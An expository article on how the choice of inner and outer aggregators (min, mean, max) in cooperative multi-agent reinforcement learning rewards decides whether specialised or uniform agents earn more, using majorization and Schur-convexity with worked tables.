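# How min, max and soft-max team rewards favour specialised or uniform agents in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

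## What a team reward adds up, and what counts as specialised behaviour

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. An agent can be a robot, a game character or any other program that chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and in current work this is usually a neural network. At the start of training, the networks act more or less at random. After the agents act, the environment returns the reward as a number, and the learning algorithm adjusts the networks to make actions that led to high rewards more likely.

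*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the cooperative case by its single joint reward. At every step, each agent receives its own partial view of the world and picks an action. The agents' actions and the current state of the world together determine the reward and what happens next. The agents try to maximise the return, the sum of these rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. Learning alongside other agents is harder than learning alone because each agent changes what the others learn from (*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

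A team reward combines what all the agents did into one number. A designer can add up the agents' contributions, count only the largest, or count only the smallest, and the choice can favour agents that split into roles, agents that act alike, or neither. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) investigate which rules have which effect in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*

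### A task with three landmarks

A small and much-used test task shows what is at stake. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, described it under the name "cooperative navigation": agents move about a plane and have to cover a set of landmarks between them. Most researchers now meet it as simple_spread, in the public code of PettingZoo's *Simple Spread*. Three agents and three landmarks start at random places in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. The agents have 25 steps in which to push themselves left, right, up or down, or do nothing. At each step the code finds, for every landmark, the distance to the closest agent. It adds the three distances, and the negative of the sum is the shared reward. The formula appears in *Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller* (2019):

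R = −Σⱼ minᵢ dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance from agent i to landmark j. The best possible value is 0, with an agent on every landmark.

In the default game, an agent also loses 1 point for each collision it is involved in. According to MPE2's current documentation, *Simple Spread*, a setting called local_ratio gives this private penalty and the shared coverage term equal weight by default, so simple_spread has a pure team reward only when local_ratio is 0. Only the coverage term matters here.

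### The effort table

Amir and colleagues describe such tasks with a table that has a row for each agent and a column for each task. The entry in row i and column j is agent i's effort on task j. Effort is abstract, so it can stand for the troops sent to a battlefield or how close a robot is to a goal. It is never negative, and each agent has a budget of 1 to divide among the tasks.

The team reward then comes about in two steps. An inner aggregator T takes one column, the efforts of all agents on one task, and turns it into a score for that task. An outer aggregator U combines the task scores into the reward:

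R = U(T(column 1), …, T(column M))

Both rules must satisfy two conditions. First, more effort must never lower the result, so an agent has no reason to leave part of its budget unused. Second, swapping two agents or two tasks must not change the result. This symmetry means that no agent is better than another at any task, so if the team earns a higher reward when agents behave differently, the cause is the reward rule rather than differences in ability. When a task unfolds over time, the environment fills in a new table at each step and gives the reward for it.

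A team is uniform if all its rows are the same and specialised if its rows differ. Agents in a uniform team can still divide their effort between tasks, for example if every agent gives 0.75 to the first task and 0.25 to the second.

| | Uniform team, task 1 | Uniform team, task 2 | Specialised team, task 1 | Specialised team, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
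| Mean of the column | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Max of the column | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Min of the column | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both teams put the same total effort into each task. Only the spread within a column differs, and the inner aggregator determines whether that spread raises the score, lowers it or leaves it alone. (A rule that rises as a fixed total becomes more unequal is Schur-convex, and the general theory rests on this property.)

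The heterogeneity gain is the highest reward a team can earn when its agents may differ, minus the highest it can earn when they must be alike. Suppose the outer rule is the mean. With max as the inner rule, the specialised team earns 1 and a uniform team earns 0.5 however it divides its effort, so the gain is 0.5. With min as the inner rule, the highest reward is 0.5 for both kinds of team, so the gain is 0.

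The gain is never negative, because agents that are allowed to differ can still behave identically. It is 0 under both the inner mean and the inner min, but the specialised team in the table earns the same as the uniform team under the mean and nothing under the min. A gain of zero therefore doesn't show whether specialisation leaves the reward unchanged or lowers it. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at how much a specialised team would lose.

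### Different behaviour and different networks

Each row of the effort table records what one agent contributes, whatever network produced it. Researchers usually control the networks, not the rows. They either train one shared network, which every agent runs on its own observations, or give each agent a separate network. Sharing speeds up learning because all agents' experience trains the same weights. It also means that two agents with identical observations will choose their actions in the same way.

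Agents seldom observe the same thing. In simple_spread, each agent observes the landmarks and the other agents relative to its own position, so one shared network could in principle learn a rule such as "go to the landmark that no one else is close to" and produce specialised behaviour, with three agents going to three different landmarks.

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter definition, under which agents differ in behaviour only if they can respond differently to the same input. By that standard, robots that share a network show only "apparent" heterogeneity, however far apart they drive. The effort table uses a more lenient standard based on outcomes, so a team can be specialised by one definition and uniform by the other. Two of the three people who wrote the paper with the stricter definition also wrote the one with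 the lenient definition.

The stricter definition does capture a real difference in how fragile the division of roles is. Bettini and colleagues placed two identical robots at opposite ends of a corridor too narrow for both, with two recesses in the middle, and gave each a goal at the far end, so one had to make way for the other. With separate networks, the robots learned this in about 20 training iterations. With a shared network, they needed about 300, because the network had to infer from positions and velocities which robot should yield. On real robots, the velocity estimates were noisy and the shared-network pair kept swapping roles near the recesses, so only 5 of 10 runs finished within 60 seconds. The pair with separate networks did as well as in simulation. A common remedy is to add an index number to each agent's observations so that a shared network can distinguish the agents,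 though this tends to work less well as the number of roles grows.

A shared network forces agents to compromise if nothing tells them apart. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assigned two agents a goal each but gave both the same kind of observation, the relative positions of all the goals. Agents with one shared policy learned to settle midway between the goals. When both agents had to reach the same goal instead, the shared policy did best, and forcing the agents to differ lowered the reward. The paper measures difference with System Neural Diversity, the average distance between the actions that the agents' policies prescribe for the same observations. This is zero for every shared network. A shared-network team that covered all three landmarks of simple_spread would therefore score zero, even though its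 effort table would have three different rows.

Experiments therefore report the reward that agents learn to earn with separate networks minus the reward they learn to earn with a shared network. We can call this difference the measured gain. It can be larger or smaller than the theoretical gain. Amir and colleagues trained agents to cover different goals and then gave them a sensor for detecting one another. As the sensor's range increased from 0 to 0.35, the measured gain shrank because the shared-network agents could now see each other and pick different goals. The reward function and the theoretical gain stayed the same. The measured gain can also be negative when the best plan is for all agents to do the same thing, because separate networks tend to find that plan more slowly and may still earn less when training stops.

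### Smallest distance, greatest closeness

The simple_spread reward contains a min over agents. In the table of efforts, specialists earned nothing under a min over agents, yet the agents in simple_spread do best by spreading out.

The conflict disappears once one notices that distance is a cost. Efforts are things of which more is better, so distance has to be turned round before it can go into the table. Let the closeness of agent i to landmark j be cᵢⱼ = D − dᵢⱼ, where D is any fixed number. The agent with the smallest distance is the agent with the greatest closeness, so minᵢ dᵢⱼ = D − maxᵢ cᵢⱼ. Putting this into the formula for M landmarks gives

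R = Σⱼ maxᵢ cᵢⱼ − M·D

The last term is constant, so it does not affect which behaviour is best. The rest is a sum over tasks of a max over agents, which is, apart from the factor M, an outer mean with an inner max.

A simple example shows how much the inner rule matters. Two landmarks are 2 units apart, and two agents stand on the line between them.

| Where the agents stand | Closest agent counts, summed over landmarks | Farthest agent counts, summed over landmarks | Closest agent counts, worst-covered landmark only |
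|---|---|---|---|
| One on each landmark | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Both halfway | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Both on the same landmark | −2 | −2 | −2 |

When the closest agent counts, splitting up earns 2 points more than any position the agents could share. When the farthest agent counts instead, splitting up is the worst of the three arrangements, because each landmark has an agent 2 units away. The greatest distance is the smallest closeness, so this reward has an inner min. When only the worst-covered landmark counts, splitting up is again best. Agents who must stay together now earn the most at the halfway point, whereas under the sum they earn the same anywhere on the line.

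An agent's closeness to the different landmarks need not add up to 1, so it is not quite effort in the theory's sense. The agent is still limited because it cannot be in two places. In simple_spread, this is enough to favour spreading out, since no single spot is at distance zero from two separate landmarks and agents who huddle together always fall short of the 0 that a well-spread team reaches. In their own navigation experiments, Amir and colleagues rescale distances so that each agent's row does sum to 1. With M goals, they calculate an agent's effort on a goal by subtracting that goal's share of the agent's total distance to all goals from 1, then dividing the result by M − 1. With two goals, an agent on a goal has the row (1, 0), and an agent halfway between them has (0.5, 0.5). With three goals, an agent standing exactly on one of them gets an effort of only 0.5 for it, so the theory's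 complete specialist, with a 1 in one column, cannot occur.

The effect of the min also depends on what it is taken over. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Hierarchical Graph Attention Network* (2019) has a task with the same name, cooperative navigation, but takes the min over landmarks, so each agent receives minus the distance to its own nearest landmark. Three agents on one landmark would all receive the full distance reward while the other two landmarks were empty, and only the collision penalty gives them a reason to move apart. Results from the two versions therefore concern different rewards.

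### A min over tasks and a min over agents

Amir and colleagues remark that rewards containing a min, which designers mostly choose when they want a single agent to go after each goal, call for diverse behaviour. This makes sense if the min is over distances, as in simple_spread. If it were over efforts, the remark would contradict their theory, in which an inner min never gives specialists an advantage. Lowe and colleagues give another example of a min over distances, a game in which the team's reward depends on the minimum distance of any agent to a single target, so only one agent has to go there.

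Even when every quantity is defined so that more is better, a min can be taken over agents or over tasks, and the two have opposite effects. A min over agents sets a task's score to the lowest effort any agent puts into it. One absent agent brings that score to zero, so the agents do well to act alike. A min over tasks sets the team reward to the lowest task score. One neglected task brings the reward to zero, so if a single agent is enough to complete a task, the team does well to spread out across tasks.

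A description of a team reward therefore has to name both rules, usually with the outer one first. Under (min, max), the min over tasks of the max over agents, the specialised team of two earns 1 and the best uniform team earns 0.5. In a navigation task, this means that "each agent should go to a different goal and all goals should be covered". Under (max, min), the max over tasks of the min over agents, the same specialised team earns 0, and a uniform team earns 1 by putting all its effort into one task. In the navigation task, this means that all agents should go to the same goal.

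## Proofs that the curvature of the reward decides whether specialists earn more

In the two-agent example, both teams put the same total effort into each task and differed only in how evenly the agents shared it. To generalise the example, Amir and colleagues need a way to say that one column of efforts is more uneven than another, and a way to describe how an aggregator responds to unevenness. Mathematicians developed both in the early twentieth century.

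### Which of two columns is more uneven

Suppose three agents put the efforts x = (0.7, 0.3, 0) into a task, and compare this with y = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Both columns add up to 1. Sort each from largest to smallest and keep a running total. For x the running totals are 0.7, 1 and 1, and for y they are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Those of x are never below those of y, and the two agree at the end. In that case x majorizes y, written x ≻ y. For columns of N efforts, sorted in this way, the condition is

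x₁ + … + xₖ ≥ y₁ + … + yₖ for every k, with equality at k = N

An equivalent description is easier to use in proofs. One column majorizes another if a series of transfers turns the first into the second. Each transfer must move effort from an agent with more to an agent with less, without widening the gap between them. Here a single transfer of 0.2 from the first agent to the third turns x into y. Tang and Tkocz (2026), in *Szarek and Ball made simple*, call this "robbing Peter to pay Paul".

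Among columns that sum to 1, the even split (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is at the bottom of the order because every other column majorizes it, and (1, 0, 0) is at the top. Most of the theory follows from the fact that a uniform team always produces even columns. Some pairs of columns can't be ordered. For example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a larger top entry than (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), but its two largest entries have a smaller sum (0.8 against 0.9), so neither column majorizes the other.

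Dym and Katsnelson (2007), in *Contributions of Issai Schur to Analysis*, trace this comparison to the economist Lorenz's work, at the start of the twentieth century, on how unequally a population shares its wealth. Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya named it majorization in 1934.

An aggregator f is Schur-convex if f(x) ≥ f(y) whenever x ≻ y, so that it rises, or at least never falls, as a fixed total becomes more uneven. It is strictly Schur-convex if f(x) is always greater than f(y), except when x and y are the same numbers in a different order. Schur-concave aggregators go the other way. The two columns above give these scores:

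| Aggregator | x = (0.7, 0.3, 0) | y = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 0.58 | 0.38 | strictly Schur-convex |
| Max | 0.7 | 0.5 | Schur-convex |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | both |
| Min | 0 | 0.2 | Schur-concave |
| Sum of square roots | 1.38 | 1.70 | strictly Schur-concave |

Max is not strictly Schur-convex when there are three or more agents. The column (0.5, 0.5, 0) majorizes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), yet both have a max of 0.5. This matters below because one of the theorems requires strict Schur-convexity.

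### A convexity test for sums

Checking every pair of columns would be hopeless, but many aggregators have the form

f(x) = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x_N)

and for these it is enough to look at g, a function of one number. If g is convex, f is Schur-convex. If g is concave, f is Schur-concave. Strictness carries over as well.

This holds because the slope of a convex g never decreases, so each further bit of effort adds at least as much as the bit before it. If an agent with a lot of effort hands some to an agent with little, the sum loses at least as much as it gains, so it falls or stays the same. A series of such transfers leads from x to every column that x majorizes. Schur proved the result in 1923. Buliga's *Majorisation with applications to the calculus of variations* includes the converse, due to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, that x majorizes y if the two have the same total and every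 convex g gives x at least as large a sum as y.

The simplest case is a power, g(r) = rᵗ. The aggregator is then strictly Schur-convex for t > 1 and strictly Schur-concave for 0 < t < 1. At t = 1 it is the total effort, which no transfer can change.

Other smooth aggregators need a test with derivatives. A symmetric f is Schur-convex exactly when, for every pair of agents i and k,

(xᵢ − xₖ)(∂f/∂xᵢ − ∂f/∂xₖ) ≥ 0

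The test is that a little extra effort must count for at least as much when it comes from the agent who already contributes more. According to Dym and Katsnelson, Schur showed that every smooth Schur-convex function passes this test, and Ostrowski later showed that passing it is enough to make a smooth function Schur-convex. The soft-max aggregator needs a test of this kind because each of its weights depends on all the inputs.

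"Curvature" is a slightly loose term here. Every symmetric convex function is Schur-convex and every symmetric concave function is Schur-concave, but neither converse holds. For example, the product of two agents' efforts, r₁r₂, is Schur-concave because, for a fixed total, it is largest when the efforts are equal. It is not concave, since it quadruples when both efforts double. The relevant property is how the score changes as the agents redistribute a fixed total, not how it changes when they all do more.

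### A Schur-concave inner rule gives no gain

The heterogeneity gain is zero if every task's inner aggregator is Schur-concave, meaning that its value never rises as effort becomes more uneven (Theorem 3.2, the easiest of the paper's three main theorems).

To prove it, we make any team uniform by replacing each agent's row with the average of all the rows. Each row still adds up to 1. The entries in each column, which represent effort on one task, are now equal, with the same total as before. The old column therefore majorizes the new one, and a Schur-concave inner rule scores the new column at least as high. The outer rule never falls when task scores rise, so the team reward is at least as high as before. This holds even for the best specialised team, so some uniform team always does at least as well.

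Suppose agent 1 has the row (1, 0) and agent 2 has (0.5, 0.5). Averaging gives both agents the row (0.75, 0.25).

| Score | Specialised team | Averaged team |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots, task 1 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Sum of square roots, task 2 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Sum of squares, task 1 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| Sum of squares, task 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Averaging raises both scores when they use square roots, whichever outer rule is then applied to them. It lowers both when they use squares, and the next theorem relies on this effect.

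The proof works for any outer rule that never falls as a task score rises, such as a min, a max or a product. Amir and colleagues apply the result to Colonel Blotto, a classic game in which commanders divide their troops among several battlefields. In their team version, several friendly colonels with equal armies face an opponent whose strategy is fixed, and the team wins a battlefield if its combined force there is larger than the opponent's. Because the score depends only on the combined force, one colonel sending 100 soldiers has the same effect as two sending 50 each. The inner rule is therefore both Schur-concave and Schur-convex, and a team of colonels with different plans can do no better than a team whose colonels all follow the same plan.

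### A strictly Schur-convex inner rule usually gives one

Now suppose that troops under different colonels work badly together, so that 50 troops from each of two colonels are worth less than 100 from one. The inner aggregator is then strictly Schur-convex, and Theorem 3.1 applies. The theorem requires every inner aggregator to be strictly Schur-convex and the outer aggregator to be strictly increasing, so that raising any task score raises the reward. Under these conditions, either the heterogeneity gain is positive or every best uniform team puts all its effort into a single task.

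A small exchange of effort between two agents proves this. Suppose a best uniform team divides its effort between at least two tasks, say tasks 1 and 2. One agent moves a small amount ε from task 2 to task 1, and another moves ε from task 1 to task 2. Both agents still spend exactly their budget, and the total effort on each task is unchanged, but the columns for tasks 1 and 2 are no longer even. By strict Schur-convexity, the scores for both tasks go up. The other tasks' scores don't change, so the team now earns more than the best uniform reward.

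The last two rows of the table above, read from right to left, give an example. Two agents that each have the row (0.75, 0.25) exchange 0.25 of effort and end up with (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Under the sum of squares, the task scores rise from 1.125 and 0.125 to 1.25 and 0.25.

Amir and colleagues prove the theorem with a larger rearrangement, which keeps each task's total effort but packs it into as few agents as possible. If a task's total is 2.4, two agents work on it full time, and a third contributes the remaining 0.4 and also takes on leftovers from other tasks. The small exchange proves the same statement more simply, but the packing gives a better idea of what a good specialised team looks like. Both arguments show only that the gain is above zero, not how large it is.

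The exception arises when the small exchange is impossible. If every agent already puts all its effort into task 1, none has any effort on task 2 to trade.

### When everyone on one task is already the best plan

The exception can reduce the gain to zero. In one example, the inner rule is the sum of squared efforts and the outer rule is a plain sum. Both conditions hold, because the inner rule is strictly Schur-convex and the outer rule is strictly increasing. The reward is the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Since no effort exceeds 1, its square is at most the effort itself, so each agent adds at most 1 and a team of N agents can earn at most N. The team earns exactly N whether all its agents work on task 1 or each works on a different task, so the gain is zero.

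With two agents and two tasks, replacing the plain sum with a sum of square roots changes the result. If each agent takes one task, both task scores are 1 and the reward is √1 + √1 = 2. If both agents have the row (c, 1 − c), the scores are 2c² and 2(1 − c)², and the reward is

√2·c + √2·(1 − c) = √2 ≈ 1.41

whatever c is. The gain is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Some of the best uniform teams now divide their effort between the tasks, so the exception no longer applies.

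It would be a mistake to conclude that a best uniform team with all its effort on one task always means no gain. The theorem leaves that case open. This can be checked by letting the outer rule be the sum of the task scores raised to a power p, with the sum of squares still inside and still two agents and two tasks:

| Power p in the outer rule | Both agents on task 1 | Both agents half and half | One agent on each task | Heterogeneity gain |
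|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 1.07 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 2 | 0.32 |

At p = 0.9, the best uniform team has both agents on one task, so Theorem 3.1 does not determine whether specialists earn more, but they do. At p = 2, the gain is zero even though specialists earn only half as much as the best uniform team.

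As the outer rule becomes more concave, the gain from specialising rises to a peak at p = 0.5 and then shrinks. It shrinks because, for small p, the outer rule comes close to counting how many tasks get any attention. A uniform team can attend to both tasks by splitting its time, so it loses less by being uniform.

### Convex inside, concave outside

In all three rows with a positive gain, the inner function is convex and the outer function is concave. Amir and colleagues state this as a general corollary, in which each task score is a sum of g(effort) over the agents and the team reward is a sum of h(task score) over the tasks. The heterogeneity gain is positive if g is strictly convex and nonnegative, h is strictly concave and increasing, and g(0) = h(0) = 0.

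The corollary is true, but its proof has a gap. Applying Theorem 3.1 requires ruling out the exception by showing that the best uniform team splits its effort. The proof instead shows that agents who each work full time on a different task earn more than agents who all work on the same one. This doesn't establish what the best uniform team does, because a team whose agents work on different tasks is specialised. In the row for p = 0.9, all the conditions of the corollary hold, but the best uniform team puts all its effort into one task.

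The gap is easy to close by treating the two possibilities separately. If some best uniform team divides its effort between two or more tasks, the small exchange from the proof of Theorem 3.1 raises its reward. If instead every agent works on task 1, the reward is h(N·g(1)). Send one of them to task 2, and it becomes

h((N − 1)·g(1)) + h(g(1))

Splitting a score between two tasks earns more than putting it all on one, because a strictly concave function that starts at zero gives more in total for two separate positive amounts than for their sum. The first units of score on a task that no agent has worked on add more reward than the last units on a task that many agents share. A specialised team therefore earns more than the best uniform one. The argument requires at least two agents and two tasks, but there can be fewer tasks than agents.

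A team loses reward when its agents split a task equally, because the inner rule is convex, and when they neglect a task, because the outer rule is concave. A uniform team can avoid one of these losses but not both.

The widely used (min, max) reward fits this description informally, but Theorem 3.1 does not cover it in general. Max is not strictly Schur-convex for three or more agents, and min is not strictly increasing, since raising one task's score has no effect while another task's score is lower. Amir and colleagues calculate the gain for this pair directly.

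### A convex outer rule needs an extra condition

A mirror image of these results for the outer rule, with a Schur-convex U favouring uniform teams, is plausible but does not follow directly from majorization. Such a U rises with inequality among the task scores, so it should be best to concentrate on one task, which a uniform team can do. But majorization only compares lists with the same total, and the total of the task scores can depend on how the agents share the work, even though the total effort on all tasks is always N.

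Theorem 3.3 gets round this by assuming the difficulty away. Suppose that task scores are never negative, that a task without any effort scores zero, and that the scores add up to the same constant C for every possible team. If U is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero. The proof takes two lines. Among all lists of scores with the total C, the list (C, 0, …, 0) majorizes every other, so no team can earn more than U(C, 0, …, 0). If all agents work on task 1, every other task scores zero and task 1 must score C, so a uniform team reaches that limit. (Ordinary Schur-convexity would do. The proof makes no use of the word "strictly".)

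With three or more tasks, the constant-total condition allows only one kind of inner rule. Suppose the agents move some of their effort from task 2 to task 1 and leave task 3 alone. The scores of tasks 1 and 2 must keep the same total, whichever agents moved the effort and however much they already spend on each task. This forces each score to be a fixed multiple of the total effort on the task. Such a rule is both Schur-concave and Schur-convex, and Theorem 3.2 already gives a gain of zero for it under any outer rule. Theorem 3.3 therefore adds something new only for two tasks, where some S-shaped inner rules also meet the condition, such as the sum of 3r² − 2r³ over the agents.

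Without the condition, the conclusion can fail. Suppose there are two agents and two tasks, with max as the inner rule and the sum of squares as the outer rule. Specialists score 1 on each task and earn 1² + 1² = 2. A uniform team with the row (c, 1 − c) earns c² + (1 − c)², which is at most 1. The gain is therefore 1, even though the outer rule is strictly Schur-convex. With M agents and M tasks, the same reward gives a gain of M − 1.

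The row for p = 2 in the earlier table has the same outer rule but no gain. When one agent already works full time on a task, adding a second doubles the task's score under a sum of squares, and the outer rule magnifies that high score. Under a max, the second agent adds nothing, so the team gains nothing by concentrating agents on one task, however convex the outer rule is.

This makes the paper's theory less symmetrical than its usual summary, in which a concave outer rule and a convex inner rule favour specialists and the reverse removes their advantage. A Schur-concave inner rule removes the advantage in every case, but we can conclude very little from a Schur-convex outer rule alone. Amir and colleagues acknowledge the limits of Theorem 3.3, and argue from their experiments that curvature is still a good rule of thumb when the total task score varies. That may well be right for the rewards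 they tried, but the max-and-squares example is not an unusual reward.

### What the proofs assume

Schur-convex and Schur-concave functions are symmetric by definition, so the theory only covers interchangeable agents, who are all equally good at each task. Suppose instead that agent 1's effort counts double on task 1, agent 2's counts double on task 2, and the reward is the sum of their contributions. This reward has no curvature, but specialists earn more entirely because the agents differ in ability. They earn 4 when each works on its stronger task, while a uniform team earns 3 however it divides its effort.

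Whether the tasks are interchangeable matters much less. Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 don't depend on comparisons between tasks, so they still hold if some tasks are worth more than others or have a different inner rule of the same type. This is why the battlefields in Colonel Blotto can have different values. Only Theorem 3.3 needs an outer rule that treats all tasks alike.

The averaging proof assumes that more effort never lowers the reward. It shows that task scores rise, then relies on the outer rule to turn higher scores into a higher reward. Raw distances in the simple_spread table would break this assumption. A min over distances is Schur-concave, so applying Theorem 3.2 to it directly would wrongly predict no gain. The theorem applies only after distances are converted to closeness.

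Theorem 3.1 needs the stronger assumption that a higher task score always raises the reward. Without it, a designer could cap the reward at a level that a uniform team can already reach, and specialists would earn nothing extra however much they raised the task scores.

The proofs assume that agents can divide their effort freely between tasks. Averaging the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), which requires an agent to give half its effort to each task. If each agent must choose one task, a uniform team can cover only one, and specialists can earn more even under an inner mean. For example, with two agents, two tasks and an outer min, specialists earn 0.5 and a uniform team earns 0.

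The proofs assume the team can choose any table whose rows add up to 1. Robots in a room cannot stand on the same spot and need time to reach a goal, so the averaged team in the proof of Theorem 3.2 may not be physically possible. In the narrow corridor, one robot had to give way to the other because of the walls, not because of any aggregator. Amir and colleagues list this as an open question. Their analysis looks only at the reward, but the way the environment responds to the agents' actions can also give agents a reason to differ.

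## The nine combinations of min, mean and max worked through

Min and max are the two extremes of curvature, with the mean between them. Amir and colleagues calculate the heterogeneity gain for all nine combinations of these as outer and inner rules. They do this for divisible effort, where an agent can split its budget of 1 between tasks in any proportion, and for indivisible effort, where each agent puts its whole budget into one task.

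The table below lists the results for N agents and M tasks, with at least two of each. The symbol ⌊N/M⌋ means N/M rounded down. The second column gives the plan with the highest reward when effort is divisible and there are at least as many agents as tasks.

| (U, T) | Best plan | Gain, divisible effort | Gain, indivisible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| (min, min) | Every agent gives 1/M to every task | 0 | 0 |
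| (mean, min) | All agents divide their effort in the same way, whatever that way is | 0 | 0 |
| (max, min) | All agents work on the same task | 0 | 0 |
| (min, mean) | The team spreads its total effort evenly over the tasks | 0 | ⌊N/M⌋/N |
| (mean, mean) | Any plan, since all of them earn 1/M | 0 | 0 |
| (max, mean) | All agents work on the same task | 0 | 0 |
| (min, max) | Every task has an agent working on it full time | (M − 1)/M | 1 if N ≥ M, otherwise 0 |
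| (mean, max) | Every task has an agent working on it full time | (M − 1)/M | (min{M, N} − 1)/M |
| (max, max) | At least one agent works full time on some task | 0 | 0 |

The first six divisible gains are zero because min and mean are both Schur-concave, and Schur-concave inner rules never favour specialists. Under (max, max), one full-time agent earns the highest possible reward, whatever the others do.

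These pairs are easy to mix up. In a football drill with two learning players, (min, min) requires both players to attend to both the opponent and the ball. Amir and colleagues describe it as "At least one agent should attend at least the opponent or the ball", which is a description of (max, max).

The divisible gains of (M − 1)/M are correct only if the number of agents, N, is at least the number of tasks, M, a condition missing from the published table. With two agents and four tasks, the best team under (min, max) assigns two tasks to each agent, which splits its effort equally between them, and earns 0.5. A uniform team earns 0.25, so the gain is 0.25 rather than 0.75. When N is smaller than M, the gain is 1/⌈M/N⌉ − 1/M under (min, max), where ⌈M/N⌉ is M/N rounded up, and (N − 1)/M under (mean, max).

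### Why (min, max) puts one agent on each goal

Suppose three agents have three goals to cover. With max as the inner rule, a goal's score is the largest effort that any single agent gives it. Efforts aren't added together, so if all three agents give a goal a third of their effort, its score is only a third. A goal scores 1 only if some agent gives it all its effort, and a second agent doing the same adds nothing.

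With min as the outer rule, the reward is the lowest of the three scores, so the team needs a full-time agent on every goal to earn 1. No agent can work full time on two goals, so three different agents must take one each. There are six ways to assign them, all with the same reward, and the agents have to settle on one.

A uniform team can't do this. If every agent has the row (c₁, c₂, c₃), the goals score c₁, c₂ and c₃, which add up to 1. The lowest score is therefore at most 1/3, and the gain is 2/3. With M goals, the gain is 1 − 1/M by the same reasoning.

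This result requires both the outer min and the inner max. If the outer min becomes a max, covering one goal is enough. If the inner max becomes a mean, three agents that each divide their effort equally among the goals do as well as three specialists.

The pair (mean, max) has the same best plan and the same divisible gain, but it treats incomplete coverage very differently:

| What the three agents do | Reward under (min, max) | Reward under (mean, max) |
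|---|---|---|
| Each gives a third of its effort to every goal | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three work on one goal | 0 | 1/3 |
| Two work on one goal and one on another | 0 | 2/3 |
| Each works on a different goal | 1 | 1 |

Under (min, max), a team that has almost divided up the work earns less than a team that hasn't divided it at all. Under (mean, max), each newly covered goal adds one third to the team's reward. The size of the gain therefore doesn't show how a team is rewarded before it reaches the best plan.

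The simple_spread task can include both rules. Its coverage reward sums over the three landmarks, so covering a second landmark helps even while the third is empty. MPE2's documentation also describes an optional all-or-nothing test, like an outer min, that ends the episode once every landmark has an agent within a distance of 0.1.

### Ties and losses behind a gain of zero

Seven of the nine divisible gains are zero, and a zero can mean either that specialising makes no difference or that it lowers the reward.

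To separate these cases, we can compare the best uniform team with a team that has to specialise. Amir and colleagues don't publish this comparison, but the arithmetic is short. For two agents and two tasks with divisible effort, each entry below is the reward for one agent per task minus the reward of the best uniform team:

| | T = min | T = mean | T = max |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = min | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
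| U = mean | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| U = max | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Specialists win under two pairs, tie under three and lose under four.

The ties have different causes. Under (mean, mean), every team earns 0.5, so the reward gives the agents nothing to learn. Under (min, mean), it doesn't matter who does the work, but the two tasks must get equal amounts, and two agents who both work on task 1 earn nothing. Under (max, max), one agent has to concentrate on one task while the other can do anything.

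The losses also have two sources. Under (min, min) and (mean, min), specialists lose because neither task has both agents working on it. Under (max, mean), a task's score doesn't depend on which agent contributes, but the outer rule counts only the best task, so dividing the team between two tasks wastes half its effort. Both effects apply under (max, min), where specialists earn 0 and a uniform team earns 1.

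With ten agents and ten tasks, specialists receive 0.1 less reward than the uniform team under (mean, min), 0.9 less under (max, mean) and 1 less under (max, min). The gap of 0.1 is the smallest, but it is the uniform team's entire reward under (mean, min).

A loss of this kind appeared in the navigation task where Bettini and colleagues gave two agents the same goal. When they forced the agents' policies to differ the most, only one agent could reach the goal.

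### When agents can't split their effort

If each agent has to choose a single task, a team with one agent per task earns the same reward as before. A uniform team can now work on only one task at a time. This lowers its reward only when the outer rule is min, because only then did it need to split its effort. For two agents and two tasks, the top row of the last table changes from −0.5, 0 and +0.5 to 0, +0.5 and +1. The other two rows stay the same.

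This is why (min, mean) has a gain only when effort is indivisible. Five agents with two tasks can split three to two, which gives the task with fewer agents a score of 2/5. A uniform team leaves one task empty and earns 0. The gain under (min, max) rises to 1 for the same reason. Under (mean, max), the uniform team still earns 1/M by covering a single task, so its reward doesn't fall.

Some of the zero gains in the indivisible case arise because no team can earn a reward. Under (min, min), a positive reward would require every agent to be on every task at once, which is impossible. Under (min, max), the reward is also always zero when there are fewer agents than tasks, because some task is always empty. Agents can't learn from a reward that never rises above zero, but a designer might misread the zero gain as evidence that uniform agents are good enough.

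The indivisible gains also depend on agents with the same plan choosing the same task, which they may not do if the plan involves chance. Two agents who each toss a coin to choose between two tasks will cover both half the time. Under (min, max) they earn 0.5 on average, halfway between the uniform team's 0 and the specialists' 1. Random choice works less well for larger teams. Four agents choosing among four tasks at random cover all of them in only 24 of 256 cases, about 9%.

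### Colonel Blotto with divisible troops and whole coins

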